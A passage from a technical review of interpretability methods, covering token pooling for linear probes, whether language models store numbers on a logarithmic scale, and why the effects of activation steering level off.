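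Another test removes the property from a text but keeps what usually accompanies it. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) built a pain direction in 25 models and scored descriptions of injuries explicitly described as painless. In standardized units, painful sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 and painless injuries about −0.4 to 0.3. In every model, painless injuries scored higher than all the other controls, so the direction partly measured injury.

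Word choice alone can produce some of this ordering, so the intermediate scores don't necessarily reflect an internal estimate of pain. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) built a similar direction from static word vectors, which represent each word without its context, and painless injuries again scored well below painful sentences.

Context can shift a probe score even when the property being measured should stay the same. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained difference-in-means probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models. The probes usually responded in the right direction when the researchers told a model to express one extreme or the other. But asking the model to rate its state moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary message. Asking about the length of its last reply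 moved the score just as much. Scores before and after a question therefore need separate baselines.

### How pooling over tokens changes the response

A probe scores each token, and researchers must combine these scores into one number for the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mean pooling as averaging the scores of all tokens. Other methods take the highest score, use only the last token's score, or give some tokens more weight.

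The table shows four methods from McKenzie and colleagues applied to a simple case in which a harmful passage has a high logit and every other token has a logit of −2. Softmax pooling gives tokens with higher scores more weight, and the window method takes the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens.

| Harmful passage | Text length | Mean | Softmax | Best window | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
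| 10 tokens at 6 | 100 tokens | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 tokens at 6 | 1,000 tokens | −1.9 | −1.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 tokens at 6 | 100 tokens | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 tokens at 12 | 100 tokens | −0.6 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 12 |

Each pooling method measures a different kind of amount. The mean dilutes a passage's effect on the score as the text gets longer, while the maximum does not depend on how long the passage lasts. Softmax pooling is disproportionately sensitive to intensity, since doubling the passage's logit raises the result from 0.8 to 7.0.

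The order of the sigmoid and pooling also matters. If a researcher averages the tokens' probabilities, raising the passage's logits from 6 to 12 raises the score only from 0.2070 to 0.2073, because those tokens are already saturated. If the researcher averages the logits first and then applies the sigmoid, the same change raises the score from 0.23 to 0.35.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies pooling for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In its tests, attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long texts. The paper's alternative adds up the highest token score for each of several learned directions, so a long harmless text can't dilute a short attack. The paper also tests a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token. If the score jumps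 from 0 to 6 and stays there, this average goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 over the first three tokens, so the length of a passage matters at first and then hardly at all.

The best pooling method depends on the concept. In the high-stakes study, mean, softmax and attention pooling worked best overall, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. For the pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues found that averaging over tokens moved painless injuries closer to the other controls. They suggest that the final token comes too soon after the text says there is no pain, so the model hasn't fully processed that statement.

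Maximum pooling has two further weaknesses. A longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If token scores are independent normal noise, the expected maximum is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tokens and 3.2 for 1,000. The highest score may also come from a token that has little to do with the concept. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and built vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time.

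## Do language models store quantities on a linear scale?

A reading can also flatten because the model itself stores the amount on a compressed scale, such as a logarithmic one. Researchers need to know the true amount to tell this apart from saturation in the instrument. Numbers are the best test case because their values are exact.

Most studies find that language models compress large numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, but the result depends on how researchers measure the spacing between numbers. On a linear scale, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal spacing, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, while 500 and 501 are in almost the same place.

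### Spacing along a number line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models prompts that repeat numbers, such as "15=15, 98=98, 7=7, 103=". The numbers came from groups around powers of ten. The researchers took the activation at the last equals sign and projected it onto a line. They first chose this line with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. The rank correlation between position on the line and number was 0.93 to 0.97 in five of the models and 0.41 in the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B.

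They then used an index, β, to measure how the gaps between groups changed. If each gap is ten times the previous one, β is 10 and the scale is linear. If the gaps are equal, β is 1 and the scale is logarithmic. A value below 1 means the scale is even more compressed than a logarithmic one. The table compares PCA with partial least squares (PLS), which fits a line to the numbers' true values.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
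|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PLS made every model's scale look less compressed. Mistral-7B's went from almost exactly logarithmic to more stretched than linear, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Each figure comes from the layer where that method worked best, so some of the difference may come from comparing different layers.

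As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters that matched the numbers in length. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, PCA also put these strings roughly in order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and shrinking gaps between successive lengths. Length alone can evidently produce a similar pattern, although the line explained only about half as much of the variation as it did for numbers.

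### Probes that predict the logarithm

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) supports a linear code for the logarithm of a number. All of its probes predicted log₂ of the number, and "linearly" means that a linear probe did as well as a small neural network. The title seems to claim a linear scale for the numbers themselves. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, describes the result as showing that linear targets fit probe accuracy best, but none of the probes had linear targets.

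Zhu and colleagues trained the probes on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, using two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. The correlation can be high despite these errors partly because the numbers span such a wide range. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that detects only how many digits a number has can explain 99% of the variance in the logarithms (R² = 0.99). In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions clustered by length, and they became more precise in the middle layers.

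Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, also trained linear probes to predict the log₂ of a number. On synthetic questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10², a probe on Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. A 2.3% error means being off by 0.23 for the number 10 and by 23 for 1,000.

The probe did much worse on text from scientific papers, with an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The near-perfect fit therefore applies to a narrow set of prompts. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may store numbers with different roles along different directions when processing real text.

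### Distances between numbers

Cacioli measured the distances between activations, which requires no probe. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B processed sentences such as "The number 47 is a quantity", with 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. For each of the 325 pairs of numbers, Cacioli compared the distance between the two activations with the difference between the numbers and with the difference between their logarithms.

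In Llama's best layers, the logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distances, while the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithm also fitted better in all 16 of the later layers in both models, although in Qwen-2.5-7B it typically explained 54% at most. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) found a similar pattern for numbers from 1 to 100 in the language-model parts of the stronger vision-language models. PCA positions fitted a logarithm with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. Cacioli cautions that other smooth curves that compress large numbers could fit the distances about as well as a logarithm.

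Logarithmic spacing could produce Weber's law, the finding that the smallest difference people can notice is a constant fraction of the amount. If a model stores logarithms with equal noise at every magnitude, 10 and 12 are as easy to tell apart as 100 and 120.

Cacioli asked models to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger amount was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was 3 times the smaller. Llama's estimated threshold for telling two amounts apart was a difference of 20%, similar to people's, but the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference, even though its activations had the same logarithmic spacing. The spacing therefore doesn't determine how a model uses the numbers.

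A possible reason for the compression is that small numbers are more common in text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive the best scale for a model with a fixed amount of room and constant noise, if training rewards it for telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency. The optimal spacing around each number n is then proportional to its frequency p(n):

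φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

Here φ(n) is the number's position on the scale. If frequency falls as 1/n, the position is the logarithm of n. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that frequency fell more slowly, as 1/n^0.77. The formula gives a position proportional to n^0.23, plus a constant. On a scale from 1 to 1,000, this puts 10 at 18% and 100 at 48%, whereas a logarithm puts them at 33% and 67%. The models' distances fitted an almost pure logarithm, so they were more compressed than this derivation predicts. Cacioli didn't change the training data, so the experiment can't show that word frequencies cause the compression.

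### How a logarithmic scale can look linear

Suppose a model stores ln(n) without noise, and a researcher trains a linear probe to predict n itself. The table shows the best straight-line fit for whole numbers in two ranges.

| Training range | R² | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 0.99 | 10 → 9.5, 15 → 15.3, 20 → 19.5 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.76 | 1 → −1,013, 10 → −423, 100 → 166, 1,000 → 755 |

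For numbers from 10 to 20, the probe is never off by more than about 0.5, so the scale could easily look linear. From 1 to 1,000, its predictions are negative for small numbers and far too low for large ones. They still have a correlation of 0.87 with the true values. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that narrow ranges may explain some earlier reports of linear effects.

Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can combine several curved patterns into a nearly straight one. Cacioli's probe predicted the logarithms of all 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, but it had 4,096 dimensions and only 26 examples, so it could have fitted the numbers themselves just as well. PCA and distances instead depend mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. A linear probe can therefore recover the values of numbers even if the model spaces them logarithmically overall.

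### Digits instead of magnitudes

A more serious objection is that models may store the digits of a number separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to addition problems often shared most of their digits with the correct answer but were far from it in value. If the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

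They trained probes that place each digit t on a circle, at (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so that 9 is next to 0. For numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered all of a number's digits about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral-7B. A similar probe for the whole value recovered it less than 1% of the time.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) fitted sine waves of different lengths to language models' representations of the numbers from 0 to 999. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, while longer waves track larger differences. In most of their tests on six models, their probes identified more than 90% of the numbers exactly.

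Circles of a fixed size can't produce logarithmic spacing on their own. The distance between two points on a circle depends only on the angle between them, so 1 and 11 would be as far apart as 501 and 511. The compression must come from something else, perhaps the magnitude or just the number of digits. The number of digits is the base-10 logarithm rounded down, plus one, so it rises in steps as the logarithm grows.

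Cacioli tested this by using log-magnitude and digit count together to explain the distances. Log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance and digit count 8% to 15%. How models split numbers into tokens made little difference, and nouns with similar probabilities to the numbers showed no comparable gradient. These controls make digit count an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but they don't rule out separate codes for each digit. Cacioli didn't test for repeating patterns, because the plan was to do so only if the simple scales fitted badly, and they didn't.

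Digit count matters much more over a narrow range of numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found an extra jump in distance between 9 and 10, which explained another 5% to 27% of the variance beyond the logarithm. For numbers from 70 to 130, the logarithm alone had a rank correlation of only 0.14 to 0.44 with the distances at the best layer. Adding a jump at 100 raised the correlation to between 0.32 and 0.68. A jump at 15 didn't help, and one at 150 barely helped. Llama had the jump at 10 even though its tokenizer encodes 9 and 10 as one token each.

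Wu and colleagues tested whether neurons in 17 models respond similarly to a number written in digits ("17") and as a word ("seventeen"), which would not be expected if models stored only the written form. They used individual neurons that responded most to a number in the middle of the range from 1 to 40. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these neurons' responses to digits and words had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. The match was weaker in most Qwen models. When the researchers instead ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose responses rose or fell steadily, so the response pattern they found depended on how they selected the neurons.

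The evidence for a linear scale is weaker in text that uses numbers in a mixture of ways. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, labelled numbers in web text by their order of magnitude. Linear probes on three models predicted the label with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples. But the average activations for each order of magnitude didn't form a clear line, and most of their variation was spread over four or five dimensions. Among the 20 SAE latents that varied most with magnitude, none rose or fell steadily with it at any layer the researchers tested. Using one of these latents to measure size would therefore get the order of the numbers wrong as well as their spacing.

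In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how similar two numbers were. The answers reflected both the difference between the numbers' logarithms and how many characters must change to turn one number into the other. Context reduced the influence of character differences but didn't remove it.

### Changing the stored number

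Interventions can show which of these codes affect a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activations along their probe's direction for the answer to an addition problem. Across the best six layers, 73% of the answers became larger. In one case, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 changed from 6,455 to 12,515.

They also replaced the activations for one digit with those for a digit in another number. For example, when they replaced the activation for the 7 in 5,678 with the one for the third 9 in 9,999, the model answered as if the number were 5,698. A probe could read the partial number 999 from the replacement activation, but only the single digit 9 affected the answer.

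The sine-wave and digit codes can influence a model's output. Levy and Geva moved the code for one digit halfway round its circle in Llama 3 8B, which should, for example, change the 7 in 375 to a 2. The output was exactly right in 10% to 15% of cases and close in about half. A linear intervention that aimed for a particular number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Štefánik and colleagues moved activations towards the sine-wave pattern for the correct answer and fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, depending on the layer.

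The evidence for the logarithmic direction is weaker. Cacioli found that pushing along it at layer 5 of Llama changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as pushing in a random direction, but the average change in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the distances fitted a logarithm best, pushing along it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. Later layers may use magnitude in a way that this intervention doesn't affect.

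*How Much is Left?* (2026) studied the number of tokens a model has left to write, a quantity that the text doesn't state. Steering Llama-3.1-8B by the same amount toward fewer or more remaining tokens changed the average length of its answers from 227 tokens to 155 or 283, respectively. The effect was larger for shortening than for lengthening, both in tokens and as a ratio.

These experiments show that a direction affects the model's answers, but they don't establish its scale. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, counted any larger answer as a success. A stricter test would apply the same push to several numbers. If the model uses a logarithmic scale, a push that changes 10 to 20 should change 500 to 1,000. If the scale is linear, the same push should change 500 to 510.

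### Properties without a known scale

For politeness or risk, researchers can't look up the true amount. What they see is the combined effect of two curves:

r = g(e(a))

Here a is the amount in the text, e is how the model encodes it, and g is the instrument's response. Planting known amounts in the activations can reveal g but not e.

Suppose a perfectly linear instrument gives three texts risk scores of 1, 2 and 3. The true risks could be 1, 2 and 3 if the model encodes risk linearly, or 10, 100 and 1,000 if it encodes risk logarithmically. Graded examples don't distinguish the two encodings if they cover a narrow range, because even a logarithmic curve can look straight over that range.

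Researchers can test this more easily if they choose a version of the property that has units. For financial risk, they could write texts with expected losses from $10 to $1 million and check how a probe's score rises. If it rises by 1 for every tenfold increase, averaging the scores would be misleading. Losses of $10 and $1 million would get scores of, say, 1 and 6. The average score, 3.5, corresponds to a loss of about $3,200, but the average loss is about $500,000. Politeness has no unit, so a probe can at best reproduce the spacing of people's ratings.

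## Why does the effect of steering level off?

Raising the steering strength α from 4 to 6 may change a model's behaviour much less than raising it from 2 to 4. Some of this flattening occurs when the model turns logits into probabilities, and some occurs earlier, when normalisation rescales its activations. The measured effect can also level off because scores from the judge or rating scale have reached their maximum.

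### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed steering in a model simple enough for exact results. Each context, meaning the text so far, has its own vector h, which training can set freely. A matrix W converts h into one logit per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Steering changes the logits to

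W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Each token's logit therefore follows a straight line as α grows, so any levelling off in this model must come from the softmax.

The theory also simplifies the training data. It divides the vocabulary into equal groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lower-case and upper-case letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts, and the theory assumes that the model has learned these probabilities exactly. This assumption is realistic for such simple data, because training in one test reached a loss of 1.3318, and the lowest possible was 1.3317. The other assumptions are less realistic because, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, real contexts can mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens.

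The steering vector is the difference in means between contexts from the target concept and an equal number of other contexts. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, which the softmax ignores, each unit of α then changes the logit of token z by

M(z) = average of ln p(z) over the positive contexts − average of ln p(z) over the negative contexts

For example, if a token has a probability of 0.2 after every positive context and 0.05 after every negative one, M is ln 4, or about 1.39. The steered probability of a token is

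p(z) × e^(αM(z)) ÷ the sum of the same product over all tokens

Under the assumptions, M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The results below depend mainly on this separation, so they could also hold for less artificial data.

### Why most single tokens peak

As α increases, a token's probability p changes at the rate

slope = p × (M − average M)

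The average weights each token's M by its current probability, so it keeps rising as steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. A token gains probability while its own M is above the average and loses probability once the average exceeds it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that each token's probability has exactly one peak as α increases, except for tokens with the highest M, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability always falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens in it.

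Suppose a model steered towards joy can choose between "fine", "glad" and "ecstatic", with logits of 2, α and 2α − 4. The values of M are then 0, 1 and 2.

| α | "fine" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | "glad" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.532 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.937 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.879 | 0.998 |

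At α = 3 the average M is 1, so the probability of "glad" is at its peak. Its logit keeps rising after that, but the logit of "ecstatic" rises twice as fast. A researcher who tracked only "glad" would measure the same probability at α = 0 and α = 6, although joyful words have 12% of the total probability at α = 0 and almost all of it at α = 6.

### Why a concept's total probability follows an S-curve

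Adding up the target concept's tokens removes the peaks. If F is their total probability, it changes at the rate

slope = F(1 − F) × (average M of the target tokens − average M of the others)

The difference in brackets is always positive, so F always rises. The factor F(1 − F) is the slope of the sigmoid that flattened the probe scores, so F rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 1.

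In the example, raising α from 0 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 6 adds 0.41, 0.40 and 0.06 to the total probability of the joyful words. The same three steps add 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 to its log-odds, ln(F/(1 − F)). So the steering vector's effect on the logits keeps growing even as the probability levels off. Log-odds have no upper limit, but here they don't rise in a perfectly straight line, because the mix of joyful words shifts from "glad" to "ecstatic", which has a higher M. If the target tokens differ greatly in M, the total probability can even rise in stages instead of following an S-shaped curve.

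If a concept contains no token with the highest or lowest M, its probability falls to zero under very strong steering in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula and proof give zero.

### Yes-or-no answers

When a model has only two possible answers, each side has a single M and the gap between them is constant. The simplified model then predicts an exact sigmoid. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached the same prediction from a different theory. They treat steering as changing the odds that a model initially gives to a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for it. The two effects add up:

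log-odds = am + b + cN^(1−s)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the researchers fit the constants a, b, c and s to the model's answers.

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements and recorded the probability of the answer that matched a persona, such as a psychopathic one. On five sets of questions, this probability rose roughly in a straight line for steering strengths between −1 and 1, then leveled off. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers.

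If steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 raises a probability of 0.12 to 0.50, but it raises 0.88 only to 0.98. Examples in the prompt can also raise the probability so high that steering can add little more. When Bigelow and colleagues included many examples of a persona, the persona's probability was near its maximum at every steering strength. A researcher who tested only those prompts might conclude that the steering vector had no effect.

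The main results cover only the range of steering strengths over which the response kept moving in one direction, up to 3 for three personas and 1.5 for the other two. Outside that range, the formula no longer held. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect, possibly because the vector was poor or the model represents the concept non-linearly.

In other experiments, the response to steering looks linear. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards five moral concerns, including care, loyalty and authority. A straight line fitted the response for all five with an R² of at least 0.90, although the slope for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care.

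A good straight-line fit doesn't rule out an S-curve. If a sigmoid rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over five evenly spaced strengths, a straight line fits those points with an R² of 0.99. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.98, R² is still 0.96, even though the last step adds only a quarter as much as the one before. The straight lines describe the tested range well, but they give little reason to expect the same slope at higher strengths.

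### Normalisation

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which most transformers apply in every layer. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a step such as RMSNorm divides the activation by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The layer reads only this rescaled copy, so the residual stream itself keeps its length. The copy cannot exceed a fixed length, however long the steering vector is, so stronger steering can only increase the vector's share of the copy.

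Suppose the steering vector and the original activation are perpendicular and equally long, and ignore the learned weights. The share of the normalised activation along the steering direction is a cosine, so it saturates like the cosine-based text scores described earlier:

share = α/√(1 + α²)

The share along the original direction is 1/√(1 + α²). The squares of the two shares add up to 1, so increasing one reduces the other.

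To see the effect on probabilities, suppose a target token's logit is twice the steering share and an ordinary token's logit is twice the original share. The last column shows the result without normalisation, where the target token's logit would be 2α and the ordinary token's would be 2.

| α | Steering share | Original share | Log-odds of target | Probability of target | Probability without normalisation |
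|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.894 | −0.89 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 0.243 | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

The steering share is proportional to α within 10% only up to about 0.48. With normalisation, the log-odds level off as well, and the target's probability never gets above 0.88. Researchers can therefore tell the two causes apart by plotting log-odds instead of probabilities. If the plateau disappears, the softmax probably caused it. If it remains, they should look for a limit inside the model.

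Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, give a formula for the general case. If the activation has a cosine of c with the steering direction before steering, a push towards that direction that brings the cosine to t must have a relative strength of

t√(1 − c²)/√(1 − t²) − c

For an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction (c = 0), reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes a relative strength of 0.58, reaching 0.7 takes 0.98, reaching 0.9 takes 2.06 and reaching 0.99 takes 7.02. The gain from a given push also depends on how closely the activation already points in the steering direction. A push with a relative strength of 1 raises a cosine of −0.5 by 1, to 0.5. It raises a cosine of 0 by 0.71, and a cosine of 0.5 by 0.37, to 0.87.

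The activation's length also helps determine the relative strength of a given α. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the lengths of activations at the last token of a prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers of several models. The standard deviation was about 8% of the average length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. The same α can therefore put some of Gemma's activations on the steep part of the curve and others where it has nearly leveled off.

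This account assumes that only an activation's direction, not its length, carries the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva found good evidence for this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On film-review sentences, a linear probe for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate on the original activations and 92.4% accurate on the same activations scaled to equal length. A probe that used only the length was 53.4% accurate, close to chance. Results for truthfulness and toxicity were similar.

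They also compared ordinary steering with a version that rescales each steered activation to its original length. Both versions produce the same direction, and they had very similar effects on behaviour. Making an activation longer therefore seems to have little effect on the concept unless the direction also changes, and there is a limit to how far the direction can turn. In other comparisons, though, length did affect how fluently the models wrote.

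### The limit of very strong steering

At very high strengths, the output settles completely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits of a steered transformer as

logits = W × Norm(h + αv + R(α))

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, R(α) is everything the later layers add, and Norm is the final normalisation. Because each later layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, its output stays within a fixed bound, and so does R(α). The term αv has no bound. As α grows, it outweighs both h and R(α), and the logits approach

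W × Norm(v)

This expression doesn't contain h, the only part that depended directly on the prompt. Every prompt then gives the same next-token probabilities, and further increases in α no longer change them. Very strong negative steering leads to a different fixed set of probabilities, based on −v. This result assumes steering at every token position in the prompt.

The limit also differs from the simplified model's. Without normalisation, the gaps between logits keep growing as steering strength increases, and the tokens with the highest M end up with all the probability. In a real transformer the logits approach finite values, so the probability can remain spread over many tokens. The target concept's probability could level off well below 1, or at a lower value than it had at a moderate strength.

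At α = 200, most of the most probable tokens were still related to the concept. For joy, they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". But for lying they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", and for apathy "okay" and "yeah". Whether a plateau counts as success may therefore depend on which words the vector makes most probable.

### A normalisation step that weakened a trained vector

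In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) traced a weak steering effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a single normalisation step. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer, and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The model either sampled its tokens or decoded greedily, always choosing the most likely one.

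| Vector added after | Mean score, sampling | Mean score, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Layer 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| Layer 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Layer 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| Layer 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

The vectors at layers 23 and 24 did much worse than their neighbours. To find out why, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each intermediate point between the end of layer 24 and the end of layer 25. Performance largely recovered when they inserted the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation. They concluded that this normalisation limited the effect of vectors added before it.

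Training could have made the vectors longer if that had helped, so the problem was probably not just that they were too short. But the experiment didn't vary the strength of a fixed vector or establish whether the rescaling or the learned weights caused the problem. The vector at layer 22 went through the same normalisation step and still worked well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other model in the study, no layer near this depth had a comparable drop. Normalisation can weaken a steering vector, but how much depends on the layer and the direction.

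### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They used 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For most tests, they built each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt.

For single tokens, the researchers tracked the probabilities of the eight that were most likely at α = 200. This choice favours tokens whose probabilities keep rising, yet most of the eight still peaked and fell, as the theory predicts. The researchers saw the same pattern with only 10 texts on each side and when they steered only the last token. When they steered the last layer, the few tokens that dominated at high strengths generally had the most extreme values of M. At middle layers they usually didn't, so the simplified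 model correctly predicts the shape of the curves but not which tokens dominate.

To measure a whole concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether each completion expressed the concept. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, but they describe the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Steering early layers gave erratic curves. The curves were also less consistent in Llama 2 than in other models, and less tidy for lying than for joy. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, so the model wrote strings of dashes or full stops and the concept's score fell.

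Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. The researchers read what Gemma 3 1B wrote when steered towards evil and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. When they rewrote the judge's instructions to include examples of sadness and dark imagery that should not count, most of the early rise disappeared, although the steered model was the same.

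### Ceilings in judges and rating scales

In these tests, the judge's original instructions also lowered the ceiling. A single word linked to the concept was enough for a positive label, even if the text made no sense. If each word has an independent probability p of being linked to the concept, the chance that a text of n words gets a positive label is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a text is labelled joyful if it contains at least one joyful word, and each word is joyful with independent probability p, which rises with steering strength. A text of 50 words then gets the label 39% of the time when p is 0.01, 92% when p is 0.05 and 99.5% when p is 0.1. Beyond that, the share of labelled texts can hardly rise, even if stronger steering makes half of the words joyful. Longer texts reach this point at a lower strength, so the curve depends on the length of the completions as well as on the model and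 the vector.

A scale from 0 to 100 records more detail but still has a maximum. *Persona Dosing* (2026) averages the scores a judge model might give, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to 100 and 0.3 to 90, the result is 97. This distinguishes texts that would otherwise all get 100, but once the judge is almost certain of 100, a stronger expression of the trait can hardly raise the score.

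*Persona Dosing* uses these scores to choose the strength that should produce a trait score of 20, 40, 60 or 80. It fits a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall, and it skips any target outside the curve's range. On a plateau, many strengths give the same score, so the method picks the lowest. The fitting method may also create the plateau. If three strengths score 40, 70 and 60, the fitted curve gives 40, 65 and 65, which looks like saturation even though the trait score dropped from 70 to 60.

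Traits that a model already shows strongly have the least room to rise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a trait "natural" if its average score without steering is at least 70 and steering at the highest strength adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points because scores stop at 100, so it will always count as natural, even if the vector has a large effect on the activations. The label accurately describes the judge's scores, but it can't show that the trait resists steering.

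Ceilings also distort comparisons between two settings. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 2 per unit of α in a chat and by 1 when the model works as an agent, and both start at −4. The vector is half as potent in the agent at every α, but the behaviour's probability rises 0.29 times as much in the agent as in the chat at α = 1, 0.50 times as much at α = 4 and 0.98 times as much at α = 8. At α = 8 both settings are near the ceiling, so the scores barely show the difference in potency. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects ratios of slopes because such a ratio depends on the dose and "dies against a ceiling".

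## Why can small steering pushes have almost no effect?

Steering curves can be flat at the low end as well as at the top. Moving a real activation some distance often changes little in the rest of the model, and then a slightly stronger push changes the output sharply. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau. The softmax also makes probabilities rise slowly at first, but activation plateaus appear in the later layers' activations, before the softmax.

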